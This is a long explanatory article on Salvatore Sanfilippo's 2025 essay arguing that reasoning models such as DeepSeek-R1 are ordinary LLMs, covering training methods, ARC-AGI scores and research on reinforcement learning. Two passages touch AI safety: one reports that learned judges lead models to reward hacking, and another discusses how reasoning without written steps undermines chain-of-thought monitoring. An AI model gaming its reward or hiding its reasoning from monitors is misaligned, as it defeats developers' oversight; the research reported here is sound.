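# Salvatore Sanfilippo's essay "Reasoning models are just LLMs" and its argument

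## The essay and its argument

*Reasoning models are just LLMs* is a blog post of about 400 words by the Italian programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who writes online as antirez. He published it on 9 February 2025. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text and produces new text one small piece at a time. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1, write out many intermediate steps before they answer. Sanfilippo argued that these models are ordinary LLMs, so their success refutes the people who had called LLMs a dead end. He also accused those people of giving the new models a different name to cover their mistake.

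### The author and the moment

Sanfilippo created Redis, a widely used database that keeps its data in a computer's memory, and led the project from 2009 to 2020. He then left to write fiction. His first science fiction novel, *Wohpe*, which he said took two years to write, reached Italian bookshops in 2022. He returned to the Redis company in December 2024. He has never been a professional AI researcher, but he has long experimented with neural networks and dates his first neural-network library to 2003. In the post announcing his return to Redis, he complained that every day on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, he saw technical people dismissing the latest models without having tried them in any depth. He presumably had such readers in mind when he wrote "Reasoning models are just LLMs" two months later.

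Sanfilippo's essay had 100,531 views by August 2026, which is modest by his standards. His January 2024 post on programming with LLMs, which he offered as testimony from "an individual programmer", drew almost 300,000. A January 2026 post about AI and programming passed half a million, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) recorded a full day of heated discussion about it on Hacker News and a similar site, Lobsters. Programmers know Sanfilippo for writing careful low-level code by hand, so his enthusiasm for LLMs carries some weight with people who distrust the companies selling them. He had some personal interest in the subject, since he held Redis stock options and was building a Redis feature for AI applications. But the essay relies on public papers, which readers can check for themselves.

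The date matters because it determined what outsiders could know. OpenAI had shown with o1 in 2024 that a model could do much better on hard problems by spending more computation on each answer, but it kept the method private. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) listed the methods other groups had used to try to reproduce the result. Some used Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm that explores many possible continuations and keeps the promising ones. Others had several models work together. So a reasonable person in late 2024 could suspect that o1 was an LLM combined with some other mechanism.

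DeepSeek made that view much harder to believe. In January 2025 it released R1, which performed at about the level of o1. Anyone could download R1's weights (the learned numbers that make up the network), and DeepSeek also released a paper describing the training. The s1 paper followed on 31 January. Sanfilippo wrote his essay nine days later, on Sunday 9 February. His blog's feed gives the time as 19:19 in Italy.

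### What a reasoning model does

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes how likely each possible next token is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers call such a model autoregressive because its output becomes its input. LLMs usually use a network design called "decoder-only", in which each new token depends on all the tokens before it.

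Suppose a model is asked for 17 × 24. If it answers directly, it has to do the whole multiplication inside the network while it computes a token or two. With a chain of thought, it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340, then that 17 × 4 is 68, and then adds the two to get 408. Each step is easy, and when the model does the addition, both partial results are already in the text it is reading.

Breunig (2025), in *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?*, explains the benefit the same way, saying that the model treats the tokens it has written like the tokens it was given, so a longer answer amounts to a longer prompt. Well before reasoning models existed, users had found that ordinary LLMs often gave better answers when asked to show their work.

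In one example from Muennighoff and colleagues, their model counted the letter r in "raspberry", arrived at 2 and was about to finish. The researchers replaced the token that ends the thinking stage with the word "Wait", and the model went through the word again and arrived at 3. They had changed only the text given to the network. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) later complained that the industry had made reasoning traces sound exotic when "they really are just text", which the model has learned to write into a scratchpad.

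A reasoning model differs from an ordinary chatbot mainly in its training. Both begin with pre-training, by far the largest stage, in which the network learns to predict the next token of existing text. The resulting base model can continue a document, but it has not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Developers then have two main ways to train it further.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. For the multiplication above, someone would supply the worked solution, and the model would learn to predict it token by token. When the examples come from another model, the procedure is called distillation. Muennighoff and colleagues distilled their 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini, and DeepSeek used R1's outputs to train several smaller models.

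Reinforcement learning (RL) with verifiable rewards needs no worked solution. The model writes several attempts, a program checks whether each one ends in 408, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a version called R1-Zero that was trained this way directly from the base model, without SFT. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts at each question and rewarded correct final answers and a fixed layout, without scoring the content of the steps. R1-Zero reasoned well but was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 with a longer recipe that combines SFT and RL.

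### The argument, step by step

Sanfilippo opens with the accusation, then presents the technical evidence and closes with the verdict. The list below gives the steps of his argument in logical order, including the sixth, which he leaves unstated.

1. R1 is a decoder-only autoregressive model. It works by the same next-token prediction that critics had attacked, and it contains no explicit symbolic reasoning, meaning no built-in rules for manipulating symbols of the kind a calculator or a theorem prover has.
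2. R1-Zero reached reasoning similar to R1's through RL alone, and s1 needed only about 1,000 examples.
3. So pre-training had probably already given these models the internal representations that reasoning requires.
4. So reasoning models are LLMs.
5. Some people had said that LLMs were "a fundamentally flawed way to reach any useful reasoning", or to build any useful tool of some generality.
6. Reasoning models do useful reasoning.
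7. So those people were wrong.
8. The same people now credit the progress to models that are "not just LLMs". That is false, and to change the terminology in order to end up on the right side is unacceptable.

The remarks about pre-training address an objection that the argument from R1's architecture leaves open. A critic could accept that argument and still reply that R1's reasoning came from the RL stage, so that a network trained only to predict text was as limited as the critics had always said. That reply fails if pre-training had already produced most of R1's ability to reason.

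This is also the step that Sanfilippo supports least firmly. He writes that R1-Zero and s1 "hint that in some way" the representations were already there. In the next paragraph, without adding evidence, he drops the hedge and states that pre-training "creates enough representations and potential" for a powerful model to learn to reason with RL or a little SFT.

Sanfilippo does not define "LLM". On the common definition, a reasoning model is an LLM with further training to write a long chain of thought, so the essay's title is true by definition. Someone who reserves the term for models trained only to predict existing text will reach the opposite conclusion from the same facts. Usage has not settled since the essay appeared. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes "large reasoning models" as specially trained "cousins of LLMs", which implies that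 they are not LLMs themselves.

### What Sanfilippo left open

Sanfilippo's direct evidence about the design of these models covers R1. He says of OpenAI's o1 and its successor o3 only that he would rather not discuss private systems and that "it's very likely the same". This was a sensible guess, but the essay's title refers to reasoning models in general. The gap weakens his case against the skeptics less, because a single LLM that reaches useful reasoning is enough to refute the claim that LLMs cannot.

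A larger gap is that he never settles what LLMs were supposed to be a dead end *for*. His first paragraph mentions useful reasoning and useful tools of some generality, but in the last he writes only "a dead end". Many people who used such words meant that LLMs would not lead to general intelligence (an AI with something like the full range of human abilities). That is a much more cautious position than denying that LLMs can do any useful reasoning. A model that solves competition mathematics by writing out its steps plainly refutes that denial, but it could still be a long way from general intelligence.

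Sanfilippo's views at the time suggest that he was aiming at the bolder claim. Six weeks after the essay, he wrote that AI had not yet matched the best human minds and, with a few exceptions such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold, had not fundamentally advanced human knowledge. Someone who believed that is unlikely to have thought R1 had settled the question of general intelligence.

Sanfilippo had been fairly skeptical himself a year earlier. In January 2024 he thought LLMs were capable of "rudimentary reasoning" at most and could at best interpolate within the data they had seen. He reported that they failed disastrously whenever a task called for subtle reasoning. Since he too found the LLMs of 2023 bad at reasoning, his charge of having been wrong fits only those who said the approach itself could not produce good reasoning.

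Sanfilippo does not name the people he accuses of rewriting history. He gives no source for the sentence he puts in quotation marks, about o1 and R1 being more than LLMs, and it reads like a summary of many remarks. Without names, a reader cannot compare what someone said before R1 with what the same person said afterwards, and the accusation needs that comparison. The timing is also vague. In the January 2024 post, he reported that experts had almost universally retracted the idea of LLMs as parrots that recombine their training text. At the end of 2025, he wrote that certain researchers had kept repeating this idea for years and that almost everybody had "finally" stopped in 2025.

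### Three separate claims

The essay presents a technical claim, a historical claim and a moral accusation as one argument, but each needs its own evidence.

The essay's technical claim is that reasoning models are LLMs and owe much of their ability to pre-training. Evidence from network designs, training recipes and experiments can settle most of this. Whether the claim is true doesn't depend on what skeptics said, including whether they ever called LLMs a dead end.

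The historical claim is that certain people predicted LLMs would be a dead end and that their prediction failed. Testing this requires their dated statements and a decision about which version of the dead-end claim they were making. The historical claim depends on the technical one, because if R1 were not an LLM, its success would not count against a prediction about LLMs. But the technical claim does not prove the historical one, because even if R1 is an LLM, its success does not refute a skeptic who doubted only that LLMs would lead to general intelligence.

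The moral charge is the hardest to establish because it concerns motive. Sanfilippo accepts that people are sometimes wrong, although he found this case particularly aggressive, but he rejects the relabeling afterwards. A critic who honestly believed that RL had turned LLMs into a new kind of system would at worst be wrong about classification, not dishonest. A person can also pick a defensible label for a bad reason. To show that someone changed the terminology to save face, one would have to find that person using "LLM" broadly while the models were failing and narrowly once they started to succeed.

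## Whether a reasoning model is the same kind of system as an LLM

Calling a reasoning model "just an LLM" can mean at least four things: that it has the same network architecture as an ordinary LLM, that it generates text the same way, that it has the same training objective (the quantity that training tries to raise or lower), or that the whole system a user runs is the same, including any search procedure or tools around the network. R1 is the best test case because its weights and method are public. It matches an ordinary LLM in every respect except the training objective, which was different for part of its training.

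### Architecture and text generation

DeepSeek built R1 from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind its V3 chatbot. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This makes it slightly more complex than the "vanilla LLM" of Sanfilippo's essay, but DeepSeek presents it as an LLM and a rival to GPT-4. The later training changed the values of V3's weights but not its architecture, so anyone who calls V3 an LLM has no architectural reason to call R1 something else.

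R1 also generates text the way V3 does, one token at a time. In DeepSeek's template, the reasoning and the answer go between separate pairs of tags, which are also text. A long chain of thought gives the network more computation, since each extra token requires another pass through it, but the same is true of any long answer from an ordinary LLM.

### The training objective

Pre-training scores the model against text that already exists. For a text of T tokens, the loss is:

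L(θ) = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), summed over t = 1, …, T

Here θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the actual token at position t. A position adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. Training lowers the total loss, so the model gets better at predicting whatever people wrote, including their mistakes.

RL with verifiable rewards has no existing text to match. If r(q, o) is the reward for the model's answer o to a question q, training pushes up its average:

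J(θ) = E[r(q, o)], where q comes from the training questions and o from the model itself

DeepSeek's version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), decides which answers to encourage by comparing several answers to the same question. Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. (DeepSeek's larger groups and its reward for layout do not change the method.) With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation to get the answer's "advantage":

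- correct answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
- wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training then makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the six wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers. The full formula also limits the effect of any single update and penalizes the model for drifting far from a reference copy of itself. If all eight answers are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. GRPO therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes.

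At the end of 2025, Sanfilippo wrote that models with chain of thought still have "the same architecture with the same next token target". He was right about the architecture. The "target" is the same only if he meant that the model still outputs a next token. In reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the finished answer, and nobody supplies a correct next token.

Still, the two procedures are more similar than they look from their formulas. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so apart from the two restraints, a GRPO update is a next-token update on the model's own text, weighted by the advantage. If the model's answers were replaced with human documents, each with a weight of 1, the procedure would be pre-training.

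R1's training also alternated between the two objectives. *DeepSeek-R1* describes an SFT stage on a few thousand examples, then RL, then more SFT, then more RL. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts the second SFT stage at about 800,000 samples. SFT normally uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, applied to chosen examples.

The change of objective is a poor reason to say that R1 isn't an LLM. Since 2022, developers had been using RL in the final stage of training their chatbots, usually with a reward based on human preferences, and people still called those chatbots LLMs. If RL turned an LLM into something else, GPT-4 would not have been an LLM either. R1 added heavy use of a reward for correct answers.

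### Search and tools around the model

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, contrasts R1 with methods such as tree search and majority voting. It also lists R1's inability to use search engines or calculators as a limitation. If R1 worked like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which combined neural networks with a separate tree search, "LLM" would describe only one of its parts.

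R1's training used explicit symbolic programs, such as the compiler that tested its code, but these are not part of the model. DeepSeek's public service adds a keyword filter that sends risky conversations to V3 for a safety check. The filter and safety check can withdraw an answer but do none of the reasoning, and anyone who downloads the weights can run R1 without them.

DeepSeek had tried explicit search. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the team prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, then used Monte Carlo tree search to look for good answers. A second network, the value model, estimated which partial answers were promising. The team trained both networks on the results and repeated the process.

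The method was hard to scale because text offers exponentially more possible continuations than chess. When the team capped how far the search could extend each node, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. A good value model was also hard to train, so the team did not reproduce AlphaGo's cycle of self-improvement.

The team also tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step instead of only the final answer. The team struggled to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct. It also reported that using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", meaning the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's errors. The benefit did not justify the extra computation.

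DeepSeek warns that these failures do not show the approaches to be incapable of producing good reasoning models, and grants that tree search can improve answers at run time when paired with a pre-trained value model. *DeepSearch* (2025) later built tree search into RL training, with steps of 256 tokens. So DeepSeek's experience helps explain how R1 came about, but it is not much evidence about whether search can help LLMs. Sanfilippo doesn't mention the episode, although it would have helped his case.

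### Chollet's case for a new kind of system

The most serious argument against Sanfilippo's title is older than the essay and comes from François Chollet. Chollet created the Keras deep-learning library and co-founded the ARC Prize, an organization that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of small colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet designed every puzzle to be unfamiliar, so that memorized solutions would not help. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

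On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of o3 had scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. In his analysis, Chollet wrote that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models". In his view, an ordinary LLM stores a vast number of small programs and fetches the one that fits the prompt, but cannot assemble a new program for a new problem. He suggested, while acknowledging that this was speculation, that o3 could do so by searching over possible chains of thought, presumably with another model evaluating them.

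Simon Willison found the account persuasive. In *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, Willison (2024) doubted that o3, o1 and similar models still qualified as LLMs, because he thought they were clearly doing "a whole lot more" than next-token prediction. Sanfilippo attacked a very similar view seven weeks later.

Chollet had drawn the distinction three months before o1 was released. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Francois Chollet* (2024), an interview from 11 June 2024, he said that LLMs lacked "active inference", by which he meant adapting to a task while working on it. He praised a system by Jack Cole that retrained an LLM on each puzzle as it came up, and said that it would score 1–2% without this step. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, said some people expected developers to add adaptive computation or RL to a large model quite easily. Chollet replied: "It's not a straightforward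 thing. It is everything."

Chollet made the exception explicit in an undated post, copied in *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*. He wrote that LLMs cannot adapt to novelty, at least until people start "using them in a search loop" or something similar.

So Chollet had a consistent theory about what LLMs were missing. Its weak point is that he inferred how o3 was built from what it could do. He wrote that o3's improvement over the GPT series "proves that architecture is everything", but a higher score cannot prove that when the design is secret. R1 then showed that RL could greatly improve an LLM's reasoning without changing its architecture.

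Sanfilippo and the ARC Prize agreed that R1 involved no search. On 29 January 2025, eleven days before Sanfilippo's essay, ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reported scores of 14% for R1-Zero, 15.8% for R1 and 20.5% to 35% for o1, and labelled all three "no search". It labelled only the o3 preview "search + sampling". But R1 scored far below the o3 preview, so its result could not show that a plain LLM would reach 75%.

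OpenAI had the preview attempt each puzzle 6 times in the cheaper setting and 1,024 times in the expensive one. Dividing the ARC Prize's token counts by the number of attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both settings. OpenAI therefore seems to have used the extra computation for more attempts of the same length, not for a deeper search within each one. Some search could still have taken place within an attempt, but there is no sign of it in the published figures. Even without search, a system that produces one answer from 1,024 attempts is more than a single run of an LLM.

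The word "search" also makes the disagreement look bigger than it is. Sanfilippo describes chain of thought as "a form of internal search", and the R1 paper credits RL with improving "in-context search abilities". R1 can try one approach, detect a problem and go back, all in a single stream of text. An LLM can therefore search over possible lines of reasoning alone. Chollet's claim about a new kind of system requires something more, such as a separate program that manages the search.

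### What outsiders know about OpenAI's models

On the day of the o3 announcement, the OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese described o1 as "'just' an LLM trained with RL" and said that o3 came from scaling up RL further. *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024) reproduces his post. He was better placed to know than an outsider, and his description supports Sanfilippo's "very likely the same". However, his description does not cover the repeated attempts in the ARC test.

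ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI confirmed in April 2025 that the o3 it released to customers was not the version ARC Prize had tested. According to The Decoder, the released model scored 41% at its low computation setting and 53% at medium. Both scores are far below the preview's, but the medium score is still about ten times GPT-4o's. The preview had also trained on 75% of the public ARC training puzzles, so its result reflected both general ability and some practice at the format.

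OpenAI's gpt-oss models can be examined more directly because anyone can download their weights. *What Is Reasoning* (Ronacher, 2026) describes how they respond. The model writes a special token that opens an "analysis" channel, then its reasoning, then more special tokens that open a "final" channel for the answer. Ordinary software reads these markers and separates the reasoning from the answer. Even the setting for reasoning effort is text, a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the instructions, which the model has learned to follow.

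The gpt-oss models show that OpenAI has built reasoning models that are LLMs in architecture and generation, but not that its flagship products contain nothing else. Companies usually hide the reasoning of closed models, and Ronacher presumes that a simple model edits and summarizes it before users see anything. Outsiders also cannot tell from a finished answer whether a closed system made several attempts and chose among them. It is reasonable to infer that the model in these products is "just an LLM", but much less certain that the whole system is.

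### ARC-AGI after the essay

The ARC Prize has since released two harder tests. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, still uses grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, puts the AI into unfamiliar game-like environments. The 2026 scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | December 2024 | 75.7–87.5% | — | — |
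| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 15.8% | — | — |
| o3 as released | April 2025 | 41–53% | under 3% | — |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (1017) | October 2026 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| GPT-6.2 | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

On ARC-AGI-3, the latest test, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% in the spring of 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. By September, GPT-6 had reached 99.95%.

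Well before that, at the end of 2025, Sanfilippo had written that ARC had gone from "the anti-LLM test to a validation of LLMs", pointing to very large LLMs that did well on ARC-AGI-2 with long chains of thought. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) instead gave some of the credit for that year's progress to the "refinement loop", in which a system repeatedly improves a candidate program for each puzzle, and named it the year's defining theme.

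Whether one of Chollet's forecasts was right also depends on how "LLM" is defined. In June 2024 he told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that an LLM would reach 80% on ARC within a year. Six months later, the o3 preview scored 87.5%. His doubt was misplaced if o3 was an LLM, but not if its repeated attempts made it a different kind of system. That difference may amount to little more than running the same LLM many times.

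## Whether pre-training already supplies the ability to reason

Sanfilippo based his claim about pre-training on R1-Zero, the smaller models distilled from R1, and s1. Their results show that a pre-trained network can become a good reasoner with fairly little further training. They don't show that the ability was there beforehand, and researchers have argued ever since about whether it was.

### R1-Zero

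DeepSeek tested R1-Zero, its RL-only model, on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest of 30 problems for strong high school students. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and to 86.7% when the team took the most common of several answers to each problem. The model also began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not directly rewarded these behaviors.

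Sanfilippo called R1-Zero's reasoning "similar" to R1's. The revised text of DeepSeek's paper, which appeared after his essay, gives these scores:

| Test | Subject | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | mathematics | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| CNMO 2024 | mathematics | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | programming | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces | competitive programming (rating) | 1444 | 2029 |
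| Aider-Polyglot | code editing | 12.2% | 53.3% |
| IF-Eval | following instructions | 46.6% | 83.3% |

"Similar" is fair for mathematics and science, where R1-Zero sometimes did better than R1, and for ARC-AGI-1, where the two models scored within two points of each other. R1-Zero was weaker at programming than "similar" suggests. Some of that gap probably reflects practice more than reasoning, since DeepSeek attributes a rise from 25.6% to 44.8% on Aider-Polyglot to an SFT stage that included software engineering examples.

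R1-Zero's RL was a large undertaking, but small next to pre-training. The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 updates, with 32 questions per update and 16 answers per question. Even if every answer had run to the length limit, they would total about 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the 14.8 trillion in V3's pre-training.

The scores don't show what RL did to the model. V3-Base could already solve some AIME problems, so RL may simply have made it succeed more often. Or RL may have built up new methods over thousands of updates. DeepSeek credits both pre-training and RL. It describes "the emergent development of advanced reasoning patterns" during RL, but concludes that pre-trained models already have "substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks".

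### Distilled models and s1

DeepSeek also applied SFT alone to several smaller models, using about 800,000 samples. Muennighoff and colleagues list the 32-billion-weight version at 72.6% on AIME 2024. That score is not far below R1's, though R1 has about 20 times as many weights.

This impressive result is poor evidence for Sanfilippo's premise, because a model that has imitated 800,000 examples may have learned to reason from them. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in a 7-billion-weight distilled model, which solved clearly more problems than its base model even when both had many attempts.

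The s1 experiment is better evidence because its training set was so small. Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini write a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They removed badly formatted questions and most of those that either of two Qwen models from Alibaba could already solve. They then chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favoring questions with long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors.

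The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50%. Lengthening its chain of thought with "Wait", as in the raspberry example, raised it to 56.7%. The test has 30 problems, so these scores are 8, 15 and 17 correct answers, and "Wait" added two. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the corresponding scores were 84.0%, 92.6% and 93.0%.

Some details suggest that s1's training mostly drew out an ability the model already had. The researchers graded only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions as correct, so the model is unlikely to have learned much mathematics from them. It more likely learned to work at length and check itself. Training on all 59,000 examples gave a score of 53.3% on AIME, only one problem more than training on the chosen 1,000 in the same comparison. The choice of examples did matter, though, since training on 1,000 picked at random gave 36.7%.

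Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that pre-training had already exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning and that their fine-tuning "just activates" the ability. But their starting model had already been through instruction tuning, so its 26.7% score doesn't measure the effect of pre-training alone. The 1,000 traces also came from another reasoning model, Gemini. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that a follow-up, s1.1, replaced them with traces from R1, which is also a reasoning model.

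The distilled models and s1 do support Sanfilippo's argument in another way. SFT uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, so these models learned to reason by predicting text, with no reward for correct answers. But someone had to train the teacher model first, and in R1's case that took RL.

### What the pre-training data contained

Sanfilippo credits "unsupervised" next-word prediction with supplying the ability to reason. Pre-training is technically unsupervised because nobody labels the text, but a textbook problem followed by its solution teaches a model in much the same way as a supervised fine-tuning example.

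DeepSeek reports that it trained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books. These included a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". Some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such answers on purpose, but acknowledges that V3-Base may have learned indirectly from other powerful models.

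All of this is consistent with the claim that pre-training supplied the ability, but it also suggests that the content of the text matters a lot. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Gandhi and colleagues examined habits such as checking an answer or abandoning a failed approach. Models without these habits gained less from RL, and further pre-training on text rich in these habits increased the gains substantially. The ability to reason therefore seems to depend partly on pre-training with text that contains a lot of reasoning.

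### Whether RL adds abilities or makes them more reliable

If the ability is already present after pre-training, RL should mainly make it more reliable. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts. Its chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts is:

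1 − 0.95⁶⁴ ≈ 0.96

If RL raises the success rate on a problem from 5% to 60%, a single attempt is twelve times as likely to succeed, but pass@64 hardly changes. If RL instead makes it possible to solve a problem that the base model could not solve in any realistic number of attempts, pass@k rises even when k is large.

RL can also reduce pass@k. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 5% of the time. If RL raises the first to 90% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%.

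Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly when they tested models of up to 32 billion weights, before and after RL, on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when the number of attempts, k, reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

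A large k makes it more likely that a model gets a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to some of the hardest problems the base model had solved. They found at least one valid chain of thought for five of the six AIME problems they could judge, and for 24 of 25 on the easier GSM8K test. The pattern also held in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

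This supports Sanfilippo, though it perhaps goes further than he would have liked, since it implies that RL added no new reasoning ability. However, the models were far smaller than V3, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL would let a model reason beyond what its base model can do.

### The dispute in 2026

*Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual questions instead of comparing averages. The study tested two RL-trained models and their base models on 300 questions from each of two mathematics sets, with 200 attempts per question. The base models had solved, at least once, every question that their trained versions newly answered in normal use. For a model trained with an RL method called DAPO, the ordinary score on one set rose by 14.7 points, while the share of questions it could solve in 200 attempts fell by 13.3 points, or 40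 questions. Recipes that included SFT raised that share, which fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers the explanation that RL helps when the model's most frequent answer is already correct, and does harm when the correct answer turns up but a wrong one is more common. Its evidence covers one model family and two mathematics tests. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examines the network's internals, though only for arithmetic. It concludes that RL improved performance by changing which outputs the model favors, without reshaping its internal representations of reasoning errors.

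Other researchers have raised the limit. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) started from the fact that a model trained with GRPO learns nothing about correctness from a question when all its attempts fail. They sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability, gave the model a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then ran RL. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than in the starting models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5 points.

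Cai and colleagues therefore agree with Yue and colleagues about ordinary RL. Their method exceeded the limit with outside help, so it does not show that a model can do so by trial and error alone. However, they cite earlier work in which longer, carefully controlled RL widened the range of problems a model could solve.

A 2025 experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which Qu summarizes, makes a cleaner case for RL. The researchers taught models to apply functions such as f and g individually, but withheld the combination f(g(x)). RL then taught the models to combine them, and the skill carried over to new settings. Qu also reports that Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied RL directly to models partway through pre-training and improved their results at both small and large k.

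Qu argues that whether RL creates new abilities depends on what the base model can already do. If the model sometimes produces complete solutions, RL makes them more frequent. If the model has the necessary skills but rarely combines them correctly, RL may teach it to, as long as it occasionally succeeds by chance. If the model lacks the skills, it needs more pre-training or SFT first.

In Qu's own experiments with three small models, RL could fail completely when a model had mastered every individual step but never happened to write a full solution. It worked well after a modest amount of supervised practice at combining the steps. This seems the best explanation for the conflicting results. It also suggests that R1-Zero worked because V3-Base was already solving some hard problems, which gave RL successes to build on. RL may also have taught it new combinations of steps, but experiments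 on much smaller models can't settle that.

### Reasoning without written steps

More recent evidence comes from what models can do without a chain of thought. This evidence relies on perplexity, a common measure of success in pre-training that expresses the loss per token as a number of equally likely choices. A model that gave every actual next token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, rising to 100 if the probability were 0.01.

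Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that lower perplexity in the base model improves reasoning without written steps, as do some architecture changes. They saw this as a safety concern because developers read the chain of thought for signs of harmful behavior, and a model that can reason without one is harder to monitor. draganover (2026) compiled further evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* and also found a strong correlation between base-model perplexity and the ability to reason without written steps.

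These findings are directly relevant to Sanfilippo's claim about internal representations. RL for reasoning mostly trains models to write useful steps. If a model's ability to solve problems without writing those steps improves along with its next-token predictions, then pre-training is probably building something inside the network that supports reasoning.

Still, this doesn't show that pre-training also supplies the ability to sustain a long chain of thought. The effect of architecture also makes it harder to tell how much credit pre-training deserves. According to a press report that draganover cites, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a network that passes its data through the same layers repeatedly.

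OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless thinks perplexity is informative enough to compare different companies' models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his proposal to make it a shared metric for safety standards. Almost two years after R1, OpenAI, a leading developer of reasoning models, was still treating success at next-token prediction as a central measure of their capability.

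### How much credit next-token prediction deserves

R1 is an LLM whichever side is right about RL, because its architecture and way of generating text don't depend on the answer. A skeptic could still credit R1's reasoning to RL instead of next-token prediction. That argument has some force if RL adds important abilities, but little if RL mostly makes existing ones reliable.

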